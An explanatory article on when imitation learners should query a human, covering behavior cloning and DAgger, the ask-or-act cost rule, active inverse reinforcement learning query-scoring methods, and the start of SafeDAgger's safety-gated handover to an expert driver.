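# When an imitation learner should ask the human: active queries and clarification

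## What it means for a learner to ask, and when a question is worth its cost

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it, instead of from hand-written rules or a score to maximize. Engineers use it to train robot arms and self-driving cars, and large language models get much of their training this way too. The person the learner copies is called the demonstrator, or expert, though in experiments a program often fills this role. When the learner eventually meets a case that the examples didn't cover, it can act on its best guess or ask the demonstrator. Asking takes somebody's time and attention. A wrong guess may do far more harm than the interruption would, or almost none, so the better choice depends on the case.

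### Copying a driver

Driving can illustrate most of the terms used here. A state is the situation at one moment, including the car's position in its lane, its speed, and what the other cars are doing. An action is a turn of the wheel or a press on the brake. A policy is the rule by which a driver, human or machine, chooses an action in each state. A reward is a number that scores how things went. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) used a very simple reward for a simulated racing car, giving it 1 for a drive without a crash and 0 otherwise. An imitation learner usually has no such score, only a record of what the expert did.

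The simplest way to use that record is behavior cloning. The learner treats the expert's action in each recorded state as the right answer and fits a policy to predict it. The weakness of this method is that the record covers only states the expert visited. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the record contains almost nothing about what to do with two wheels off the road. A cloned policy that drifts a little reaches states for which it has no examples, steers worse there, and drifts further, a problem known as compounding error.

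*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much a clone's errors can compound. If the clone errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, then over a task of T steps its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a first mistake can spoil as many as T steps after it. For a clone that errs once in a thousand steps, on a task of 100 steps, that means up to 10 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. In the paper's test, a human steered a kart around a track in the game Super Tux Kart. The clone kept falling off the track however many laps it trained on, because the laps were all alike and didn't show how to recover.

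Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), moves the expert's advice to the places where the learner goes wrong:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The learner's policy takes control, mistakes included, while the system records every state it reaches. In early rounds the expert may share the driving, so that the recording doesn't fill up with hopeless situations.
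3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the old ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. The cycle of driving, labeling and refitting repeats, and the experimenters keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 labeled frames a round, the kart never left the track. DAgger also lowers the theoretical bound on how much worse the learner performs than the expert, from cloning's T²ε to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can worsen performance if the expert takes over right after it. On an open road u is small, but beside a cliff it can be as large as T, which makes DAgger's guarantee no better than cloning's.

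DAgger's labeling step takes a lot of work. One track of one game took about 15,000 steering labels, and DAgger requires a label for every state visited, including the thousands where the learner would have done the right thing anyway. Labels also get worse when the expert is human. Zhang and Cho point out that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, as happens when they label while the learner drives, and that constant labeling wears them out. Most later work on asking for help tries to keep DAgger's benefit without most of its questions.

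There is now some dispute about how much benefit interaction offers over behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth in cloning's shortfall is partly an artifact of how people trained and analyzed clones. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall grows only linearly with task length if the learner trains with logarithmic loss (which penalizes it more the less probability it gave the expert's action), uses one policy for all time steps, and can represent the expert's policy. Interactive methods can't improve on that without further assumptions when the data is counted in whole demonstrations.

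Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied in effect that the expert's effort should be counted per labeled state rather than per demonstration. They proved that, counted this way, a learner that requests one label at a time beats cloning, as long as an interactive label doesn't take too many times more effort than a recorded one. Interactive labels can take relatively more effort and still be worthwhile when mistakes are easy to recover from. In simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained network as the expert, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half the labels. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a robot's steering angles, a smooth, deterministic clone can make errors that grow exponentially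 with task length, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. More varied demonstrations help, as do policies that commit to several actions at a time. Compounding error is therefore a real problem, but its severity varies, and so does the value of a mid-task question.

### Inferring what the driver wants

Cloning copies the driver's actions without inferring their purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that purpose by finding the reward that the observed behavior maximizes. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) sets out the problem and its chief difficulty, which is that many rewards fit any given behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three causes. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behavior optimal, so it fits whatever is observed. Doubling every reward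 doesn't change which behavior is best. Finally, two rewards that really differ may still favor the same actions in the recorded situations.

That last case matters most for asking. For example, a driver who always slows at a corner with a school on it may be slowing for the children or for the bend. More trips past the same corner won't settle which, but one trip along a straight road with a school would. Settling it is useful because a reward can guide behavior in places the demonstrator never went. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell also thought a reward often describes behavior far more compactly than a policy does.

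Language models fit easily into the same scheme. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of one) as the action. The new state is the old text with the token added. After "The color of the sky" the model picks "is", then "blue". Pretraining on a huge body of text is behavior cloning of whoever wrote the text. Supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, is behavior cloning of good answers to requests. Developers then often fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and train against that model, which Sun and van der Schaar count as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The favorable results about cloning also apply here, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that they assume training finds the exact minimum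 of the loss, which it can't do for neural networks, and that how much the gap matters is unstudied.

### What a query returns

A learner can put three sorts of request to a human, and they are good for different things.

The learner can request a demonstration in a situation it chooses, like the straight road with the school. The person responds with a stretch of behavior, which is useful mainly as evidence about the reward. Methods of this kind typically choose the situation by expected information gain, which is how much the demonstration is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the person wants.

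A learner can ask for help in the middle of a task. The human then supplies the right action for the current state or takes the controls for a while (an intervention). This gets the task out of trouble and yields training data from the states the learner's mistakes lead to. The rule that decides when control changes hands is called the gate. In a robot-gated system, the learner decides. Zhang and Cho's car has a second network that predicts whether its steering is about to differ too much from the expert's, and if so the car hands over control. In a human-gated system, a person watches and steps in. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a two-armed folding robot trained with an operator who takes over when needed and lets go after the correction. Human gating doesn't require the robot to know its own limits, but it occupies a person for the whole run. Robot gating frees that person but depends on how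 well the robot knows those limits. The failure to worry about is a robot not asking when it needs help. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding necessary help undermines safety or the task itself.

The learner can also ask a question in words, such as "Which cabinet?", "Which file?" or "By when?" The answer is a fact about the goal or the world. It settles what to do but usually not how to do it, so it helps little if a robot can't open cabinets. For a language model, a clarifying question is text like any other action, so there may be no separate gate that decides when to ask.

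### The ask-or-act rule

To a first approximation, one inequality covers all of these. Let p be the probability that the learner's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of the query. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c, and if the human's answer is always right, it costs nothing more. So the learner should ask when

(1 − p)L > c,

which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

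Suppose a mistake carries a loss of L = 10 and a question a loss of c = 2. If the learner's action has probability p = 0.7 of being right, acting loses 3 on average, so the learner should ask. At p = 0.9, acting loses 1 on average, so it should act. The threshold between asking and acting is p = 0.8. If the loss from a mistake is 100 instead, the threshold rises to 0.98, and a learner that is 95% sure should still ask. No confidence level is high enough for every purpose, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a related point formally: a fixed probability threshold is not guaranteed to be optimal when other features of the action vary.

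People seem to follow something like this. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave about 120 people imagined requests, such as fetching a pot from one of several closed cabinets, and had them rate how likely they were to act or to ask. When a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, ratings for asking rose by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale and ratings for acting fell by about 6.6. Having two candidate actions instead of one raised ratings for asking by about 20 points, but a third added nothing, as would happen if people ask whenever their confidence is below a threshold and even odds are already well below it.

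The rule can fail if either p or the human's answer is wrong. Suppose a learner reports 0.9 in situations where it is right only 70% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 1 from acting, which is less than the question's cost of 2, so it acts. Its real expected loss is 3, so it should have asked. The mistake comes from miscalibration, a mismatch between the learner's stated confidence and how often it is right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzed a small language model that can hand a problem to a stronger one and proved that miscalibration controls the excess cost. Shaikh concludes that better calibration is worth more than a cleverer decision rule.

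Now suppose that the learner's confidence is accurate, but the human is wrong 10% of the time and the learner always follows the answer. Asking then costs 2 for the question plus 0.1 × 10 = 1 for wrong answers, a total of 3. At p = 0.7, acting also costs 3, so asking no longer has an advantage. If q is the chance that the answer is right, the learner should ask when p < q − c/L, which here is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Shaikh derives the same threshold for the stronger model.

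*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) gives a more realistic version. A simulated robot has just failed at a pick-and-place task and must choose a repair. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause the remaining 5%. When the answer is no use, the robot falls back on its own guess, and the cost of the question still counts. If that guess is right with probability p = 0.4, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4; at p = 0.8, acting costs 3.0 and asking 4.8. Asking is better until p reaches about 0.59. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of a question, rising to 0.82 when a question costs 1 and falling to 0.24 when it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask. The open vision-language models tested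 in the paper did not change how often they asked when the cost of a question changed fourfold.

### When an answer can't help

A question helps only if the human knows something the learner doesn't. More information would remove epistemic uncertainty, but no question can remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. A learner that doesn't know which cabinet holds the pots can ask the person who put them there. If it doesn't know whether a pedestrian will step off the curb in the next second, asking won't help, because no one in the car knows either.

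Both kinds of uncertainty lower p, so p alone can't show whether a question is worth asking. The learner should compare its expected loss now with its expected loss after hearing the answer. If p′ is its average chance of being right after the answer, the question is worth asking when (p′ − p)L > c. Suppose L = 10, c = 2 and p = 0.7. An answer that settles everything reduces the expected loss by 3, so the question is worth asking. If the 30% chance of error is pure chance, p′ is still 0.7 and the answer doesn't reduce the loss at all. If half of it is chance, the answer reduces the expected loss by 1.5, which is less than c. A learner that asks whenever p is low will often ask people questions when their answers can't help much.

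Even when more information would remove a learner's uncertainty, the learner doesn't always need to ask a person. In Pathak and Krishna's benchmark, classifiers working from camera images identified the cause of a dropped object only about 55% of the time, while one reading the force sensors in the robot's wrist got it right 99% of the time. The robot could get the missing fact more easily from its own sensors than from a person. Asking is also sometimes unnecessary because one action works whatever the answer would have been. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people imagined settings such as a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. When they couldn't tell what sort of thing the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if the menu had four items and to ask a question if it had eight.

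### Beyond a single decision

The rule also ignores how each decision affects later ones. An answer often improves later decisions, which is why DAgger collects labels. At p = 0.9 in the running example, a question costs 2 and saves 1, so the one-step rule favors acting. But if the same situation will come up three times and the learner retains the answer, acting costs 3 in total and the question still costs 2. This is a reason to ask more at the start of training than the rule recommends. A failure may also leave a robot in a state from which its original plan can't continue, and an L that covers only the immediate damage is then too small.

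However, waiting can bring in evidence with less burden than a question would, so Shaikh's optimal policy weighs a handover now against another step of work that might settle the matter. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can search for a missing fact before asking anyone. The higher the fee for asking, the more failed searches the agent should accept first. In one worked example, it asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

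## Choosing which situations to ask a demonstrator about

A person can see at once that a drive along a straight road with a school would help to show why a driver slows at a school on a corner. Active inverse reinforcement learning lets a learner find such situations by calculation and request demonstrations there. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea, and most later methods keep the same loop:

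1. The learner starts with a range of possible rewards and a probability for each.
2. It computes a score for every situation in which it could request a demonstration.
3. It requests a demonstration in the situation with the best score.
4. It updates the probabilities. Rewards that made the demonstrator's behavior likely gain, and the others lose.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of queries or is sure enough.

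The learner then computes a policy that does well under the rewards that are still likely. Unlike the ask-or-act rule, which determines whether a query is worth making, this loop assumes the learner will make one and selects where. The methods differ mainly in the score they use, which can matter a great deal. With one published score, the learner requests the same useless demonstration forever.

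### A nearly optimal demonstrator

To update its probabilities, the learner needs to know how likely each action is under each reward. It could assume that the demonstrator always takes the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward for good. Most of these methods instead assume a demonstrator who is usually right and who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The standard version is the Boltzmann model:

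π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. Q\*(s, a) is the total future reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, with distant rewards usually counting for less. The parameter β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. If two actions differ by 1 in Q\*, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2, and 90% at β ≈ 2.2.

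Under this model, even a demonstrator's mistakes are informative. Lopes and colleagues note that a noisy demonstrator in effect gives the learner a ranking of the actions, whereas a perfect one would reveal only the best. If a driver always slows near schools, the learner can tell that slowing is better but not by how much. If the driver sometimes fails to slow, the frequency of those failures is evidence of how much better slowing is.

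### Where the possible rewards disagree

Suppose the learner considers two rewards equally likely. Under one the driver slows for children, and under the other for bends. The driver can brake or keep going, and picks the better action 90% of the time. There are four places where the learner could request a demonstration:

- **A school on a sharp bend.** Both rewards favor braking, so the driver brakes 90% of the time under either.
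- **A school on a straight road.** The driver brakes 90% of the time if they care about children and 10% if they care about bends.
- **A car on a tow truck.** The pedals do nothing, so all actions are equally good and the driver presses either pedal half the time.
- **A school on a gentle bend.** Both rewards favor braking, but not equally strongly. Here, as an exception to the 90% figure, the driver brakes 95% of the time under one reward and 75% under the other.

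The simplest score is action entropy, the learner's uncertainty about what the driver will do. If p(a) is the probability of action a, averaged over the possible rewards, the score is −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a). It is 0 bits when the action is certain and 1 bit when two actions are equally likely. The straight road, which is worth asking about, scores 1 bit. The tow truck also scores 1 bit, although watching someone press pedals that do nothing reveals nothing about their driving.

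The rule of Lopes and colleagues avoids this. Their learner works out the driver's probability of taking each action under each possible reward, and measures how much that probability varies from reward to reward. It sorts the probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and computes

H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ(k) log μ(k),

where |A| is the number of actions and μ(k) is the chance that the driver's probability of taking action a falls in bin k. On the tow truck that probability is 50% whichever reward is true. Everything falls into one bin, and the score is 0.

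Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ignore the exact probabilities and consider only which actions are best. Their score is

W(s) = max_a Σ_r p(r) h_r(s, a),

where p(r) is the current probability of reward r, and h_r(s, a) is 1 if a is a best action in s under r and −1 if it isn't. A low W means that the rewards disagree about what to do, so the learner queries the state where W is lowest. This resembles the game of twenty questions, in which a good question splits the remaining possibilities as evenly as it can.

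Expected information gain measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. The form in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), where a person picks from small sets of candidate rewards instead of demonstrating, is easy to compute by hand:

gain = H(answer) − E_r[H(answer | r)].

The first term is the action entropy from before. The second is the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward, averaged over the possible rewards. On the straight road, the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.469 bits because the driver picks the better action 90% of the time, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. On the sharp bend both terms are 0.469 bits, and with the tow truck both are 1 bit, so the gain is 0 in both situations.

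| Situation | Action entropy (bits) | Lopes and colleagues' score (bits, ten bins) | Melo and Lopes's W (lowest is best) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School on a sharp bend | 0.469 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| School on a straight road | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Car on a tow truck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| School on a gentle bend | 0.610 | 1 | 1 | 0.061 |

If the driver brakes on the straight road, the probability that they care about children rises from 50% to 90%. A second drive there would then have an expected information gain of only 0.211 bits, so the learner may do better to ask about a different situation.

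A weakness of the rule of Lopes and colleagues is that it scores the gentle bend as high as the straight road, although the learner already knows that braking is right on the bend and would learn little about the reward from one answer. The score depends on uncertainty about the exact probability that the driver takes each action, and this uncertainty can be large even when the best action is obvious.

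### How much choosing the query saves

In one of Lopes and colleagues' tests, the learner had to find the peak of a curve, located at 0.15, along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1. The first demonstrations covered only the two ends. The learner then asked for the best direction at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, narrowing in on the peak much as repeatedly halving the range would. In a 15 × 15 grid with a single goal at an unknown cell, their learner needed about a third as many demonstrations as random querying to reach the same accuracy.

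The advantage vanished in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell's reward was unrelated to the others. Lopes and colleagues explain that an answer in one state then gives little information about the right action elsewhere, so the learner has to cover the states one by one. Choosing queries cleverly helps only if the possible rewards share some structure, such as a single goal or a penalty for every puddle.

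Melo and Lopes proved a bound that quantifies the benefit of such structure. Under their conditions, the chance that the learner has settled on the wrong reward after t queries is at most N(1 − λ)^t, where N is the number of possible rewards and λ depends on the demonstrator's error rate and on how well the available queries separate the rewards. The number of queries needed for a given confidence therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. With two actions, 500 possible rewards, and a demonstrator who is right 90% of the time when the learner assumes 75%, λ is 0.1 in the most favorable case, and about 92 queries guarantee 95% confidence. Doubling the number of rewards adds about seven queries.

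The conditions are demanding. Each reward must favor exactly one action in every situation, and the learner must overestimate how often the demonstrator errs. It must also be possible to link all the situations in a chain so that, between neighbors, the best action changes under only one of the possible rewards. This last condition fails if every policy is possible, and Melo and Lopes then expect hardly any saving from active queries.

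In their simulations, the learners needed far fewer queries than the bound. Each learner started with 500 possible rewards, always including the true one. It identified the true reward after about 10 queries in a driving task with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a 900-cell grid with trap rooms. Melo and Lopes suggest that the grid was harder because its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, so many of the candidate rewards led to similar behavior. A large number of states is therefore not an obstacle in itself. Another rule for choosing queries, based on the entropy of the candidates' preferred actions, did about as well in both tasks.

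### What a mistake would cost

None of these scores reflects whether a state matters. The possible rewards may disagree completely about a road the learner will never take, or about a choice between two nearly equal routes. In 2011, Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, proposed scoring a query by how much it should improve the learner's results:

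gain(q) = Σ_o P(o) [V(new policy) − V(old policy)].

For each possible answer to a query, the learner updates its probabilities, works out the policy it would then adopt, and compares the value of that policy with the value of its current one. This is like comparing expected losses before and after an answer, but for a whole policy instead of one decision. When the learner asks only one query, no other rule for choosing it does better on average.

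In a 21 × 21 grid with a simulated operator, Cohn and colleagues varied how much future rewards counted. When only the near future mattered, the rule of Lopes and colleagues did no better than random queries, because it asked about places far from the start. The value-based rule did best in most settings, but in one it fell behind on the fourth and fifth queries, because picking the best query one at a time doesn't always give the best sequence.

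The value-based rule is also slow. In Cohn and colleagues' implementation, it took about 200 times as long per candidate query as the Lopes rule, because it computed a new policy for every possible answer. In a driving simulation, the Lopes rule found better queries when computing time was limited to less than about three seconds, and the value-based rule found better ones with more time. A hybrid that used the fast rule to shortlist queries and the slow one to choose among them did at least as well as either at every time limit.

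Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a cheaper way to bring in consequences. Their learner takes its current policy π and computes how much it would lose from state s if the true reward were R:

loss(s, R) = V\*_R(s) − V^π_R(s).

V\*_R(s) is the best total reward achievable from state s under reward R, and V^π_R(s) is what the policy π would achieve. The learner computes the difference, or loss, for many rewards drawn from its current distribution and takes a high percentile, usually the 95th, known as the value at risk. It then requests a demonstration in the state where the value at risk is highest. Suppose that in one state the policy loses 20 under 10 of 100 sampled rewards and nothing under the rest, while in another it loses 5 under 60 of them and nothing under the rest. The average loss is 2 in the first state and 3 in the second,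 but the value at risk is 20 in the first and 5 in the second, so the learner asks for a demonstration in the first.

The learner can also use this score to decide when to stop asking. It can stop once the highest value at risk falls below a limit chosen beforehand, because its policy should then do acceptably from any starting state. Brown and colleagues suggest expressing the limit as a percentage of the best achievable reward, which is easier to interpret than a raw number.

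In 8 × 8 grids whose rewards depended on 48 features, Brown and colleagues' value-at-risk rule reduced the policy's loss faster than random queries or the rule of Lopes and colleagues. Its advantage over random queries was modest when the demonstrator critiqued the learner's own trajectories in dense grids, where almost any query was informative, but in a grid with barriers, random querying needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. For the critiques, an earlier method by Cui and Niekum, based on information gain, learned more per query than value at risk but took 866 seconds to choose each query, compared with 0.01 seconds.

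They also tested a robot that learned where to put things on a table. In one task, the demonstrator wanted a vase in the center, clear of four other objects. In another, the demonstrator wanted a spoon in a bowl among six distractors. The robot considered 50 random table layouts and requested a demonstration in the one with the highest value at risk. Over 100 trials, this gave smaller placement errors than random queries, and the value at risk stayed above the actual worst error, as a safety bound should. A program provided the demonstrations, and the researchers then tried the learned rewards on a physical robot.

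However, the situation with the highest value at risk isn't always the best one to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two rooms in a row. A choice in the first room gains or loses 2 points, a choice in the second gains or loses 10, and the learner doesn't know which option is which in either room. The possible loss is greatest from the first room, because a learner starting there faces both choices, so a learner using value at risk asks there. But if it starts in either room equally often and future points count almost fully, asking in the first room reduces its expected loss only from about 11 to 10, while asking in the second reduces it to 1. The paper still found value at risk to be a strong rule in practice.

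### Asking for a whole trajectory

Under most of these rules, the learner asks for one action in one state. A driver may find it easier to drive for a minute than to label unrelated snapshots, and Cui and Niekum note that people aren't used to naming the best action in a single state without context. A learner can instead choose only the starting point and let the demonstrator continue from there. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), a reinforcement learning agent similarly requests demonstrations of whole episodes, based on its uncertainty over entire trajectories.

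Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended expected information gain to such requests. If τ is the trajectory that follows from starting state s₀, the score is

EIG(s₀) = E_r E_τ [log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀)].

To estimate how informative a demonstration from s₀ would be, the learner draws a reward from its current distribution and simulates how a demonstrator with that reward would behave. It then compares the trajectory's probability under that reward with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. If the probability under that reward is much higher, the trajectory would be good evidence for it. The learner averages this comparison over many simulated trajectories for each starting state. Bajgar and colleagues reduced the work by simulating more trajectories from the promising states. Sampling all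 states equally took about twice the budget to match their results.

The experiments tested the method on two kinds of grid. The first was 6 × 6, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for ordinary cells, and unknown penalties between 0 and 100 for three types of obstacle (mud, water and lava). One corner held a "jail", a cell with a negative reward that the agent could never leave. The second was a 7 × 7 grid with a separate random reward in every cell. A program generated the demonstrations using the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The alternatives compared included random starting states, a rule based on uncertainty about the Q-values, single-state queries, and a 2023 rule by Kweon, Hwang and Park that adds up action entropy along the expected trajectory.

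Information gain beat random querying and both of the other uncertainty-based rules, leaving less uncertainty about the rewards and producing better policies. In the grid with the jail, the action-entropy rule failed because it requested every demonstration from the jail, so the learner learned nothing about mud, water or lava. A demonstrator who starts in jail stays there to the end, and no action makes any difference, so the model gives all five actions equal probability. This produces the highest possible action entropy, about 2.32 bits, at every step. A 15-step trajectory in jail therefore scores almost 35 bits, and no other starting state can score higher.

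The rule did better than random in the 7 × 7 grid at first, then leveled off. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that early on, high action entropy often means the learner doesn't know the reward, while later most of it comes from the demonstrator's randomness. They also say the original rule of Lopes and colleagues has the jail problem, but that rule's formula gives the jail a score of 0 because the action probabilities there are the same under every reward.

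The learner learned more from one trajectory than from one single-state answer. But the trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner learned more from that many single-state queries than from one trajectory, because it could ask each query about the state where an answer was most useful. In the grid with the jail, the difference mostly disappeared because nearly all the information was in a few cells.

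So the better format depends on how much effort each one takes the demonstrator. Suppose each step of continuous driving takes one second, while each snapshot takes five seconds to understand and answer. A person could then give five nine-step drives in the 45 seconds needed to answer nine snapshots. The experiments used simulated demonstrators and did not measure these times.

### Information that changes nothing

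A learner can find out more about the reward without learning anything new about what to do. Once it knows that lava is worse than a detour, finding out exactly how much worse may not change its route. A researcher using inverse reinforcement learning to study what mice want in a maze may care about exact reward values, but someone training a delivery robot probably doesn't.

Bajgar and colleagues' *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* therefore scores a query by its information about the policy's mistakes. For each state s and alternative action a, the learner considers

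regret(s, a) = max{0, Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π(s))},

which is how much better a would be than the policy's own choice π(s). It sorts each regret into "correct" (zero), "approximately correct" (small) and "not correct" (large), and requests the demonstration that should tell it most about these labels. The aim is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its total loss is very likely to be below a set limit.

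Choosing queries by how much they reveal about the policy's total regret can fail. Suppose the learner can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky actions, worth +50 and −100, but doesn't know which risky action is which. The safe action is the sensible choice, and its regret is certain to be 50. Because that regret is already known, a query scores 0, even though the answer could show the learner how to gain 50. Comparing the safe action with each alternative separately reveals the uncertainty.

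In a 10 × 10 random grid with two possible starting cells, a version of the rule that gives more weight to states the policy often visits had no remaining loss by the 50th query. Value at risk and information gain about the reward both did worse. The unweighted version of the new rule also did worse, so the improvement came from concentrating on those states. When the agent could start anywhere in an 8 × 8 grid, value at risk and the rules based on reward and on regret all performed about equally well. The rewards in these grids were unrelated from cell to cell, the setting in which Lopes and colleagues found no benefit from active queries. The benefit seems to depend on the rule and the task as well as on structure in the rewards.

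Bajgar and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expected number of queries, the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with a noisy demonstrator and a PAC policy as the goal. The limit is very loose. For the 10 × 10 grid, with a permitted loss of 0.1 and a 10% chance of exceeding it, the limit is about nine trillion queries, but the weighted rule needed only 50 to meet that standard. The limit is still useful because it shows that the learner can't get stuck. Until the policy is good enough, some query always offers at least a minimum amount of information.

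### Beyond grids and simulated demonstrators

Bajgar and colleagues leave continuous states to future work in both papers. In the PAC experiments, the slow step was recalculating the reward probabilities after each demonstration, not computing the score. The recalculation took from about five seconds on the smallest grid to five minutes on the largest, and a person would have to wait that long between queries. Bajgar and colleagues tried a faster approximation but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries.

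Most of these methods also assume that the learner knows the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removes this assumption with an algorithm that explores an unknown environment while learning about the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration. A learner might request one demonstration on a dry road and another on ice, since a preference that doesn't affect behavior on one may show clearly on the other. The algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then requests demonstrations where it expects to learn the most. After n rounds, the error from applying the learned reward to the other dynamics in the set is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of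 the size of the set. In experiments, the algorithm learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines.

The model of the demonstrator is harder to do without. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the learner knows β, and their simulated demonstrators follow exactly the model that the learner uses to interpret them. A real person may be less reliable than the learner assumes. Suppose the learner assumes that the driver picks the better action 90% of the time, but the driver does so only 70% of the time. After two drives on the straight road that both point to the same reward, the learner gives that reward a probability of 98.8%, but the correct figure is 84.5%. A learner that stops when it is 95% sure would stop too early. Melo and Lopes guard against this by requiring the learner to overestimate the error rate, which means it needs more queries.

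People can also depart from the model in ways that no value of β describes. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, question the assumption that a single fixed reward explains everything a demonstrator does. A person visiting several places may leave the same spot in different directions, depending on which place comes next. Their method instead infers a series of subgoals, and its uncertainty can guide requests for demonstrations.

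There is little evidence yet on how well these scoring rules work with ordinary people. Cohn and colleagues, Melo and Lopes, and Bajgar and colleagues all used programs as demonstrators. Brown and colleagues used human demonstrations in one task, a simulated three-lane highway, but gave those demonstrations themselves, controlling the car from a keyboard. That task had no known true reward, so they could show which situations the learner picked but not how much the answers improved its driving.

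## Asking for help when the learner's action is likely to be wrong

A robot in the middle of a task can't pick which situation to ask about, so its gate has to apply the ask-or-act rule at every step. But an imitation learner has no easy way to estimate its expected loss from acting, because comparing its action with the expert's would mean consulting the expert, which the gate is supposed to avoid. The first robot gates therefore relied on substitutes for this loss. One was a prediction of how far the robot's action is from the expert's, and another was a measure of how unfamiliar the state is. Many gates in use today are based on these two.

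### Predicting a disagreement

Zhang and Cho called their method SafeDAgger. It starts from the discrepancy between the learner's policy π and the expert's policy π\* in a state s:

discrepancy(s) = ‖π(s) − π\*(s)‖²

For their simulated racing car, the discrepancy is the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's steering angles, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignores the brake. A state counts as safe if the discrepancy is at most a threshold τ, so "safe" only means that the learner and the expert would steer almost alike. They set τ to 0.0025, which allows the angles to differ by up to 0.05, or one fortieth of the steering range. About 22% of the first training examples were unsafe by this standard.

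While the learner drives, the expert's steering angle is unknown, so the car's second network predicts whether the discrepancy exceeds τ. This safety network reuses the features the driving network extracts from the camera image. Its task may be easier than driving, because it doesn't have to find the right angle and may only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. In the sample images Zhang and Cho examined, it seemed to flag mainly other cars and the start of sharp curves.

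Training goes as follows:

1. The expert drives and produces two sets of recordings.
2. The driving network learns to steer from the first set. The safety network learns from both sets which states have a discrepancy above τ.
3. The car drives with both networks running. When the safety network predicts a discrepancy above τ, the expert takes the wheel.
4. The system keeps the states in which the expert took over, labeled with the expert's actions, and discards the rest.
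5. Both networks train again on the enlarged collection, and the process repeats from step 3.

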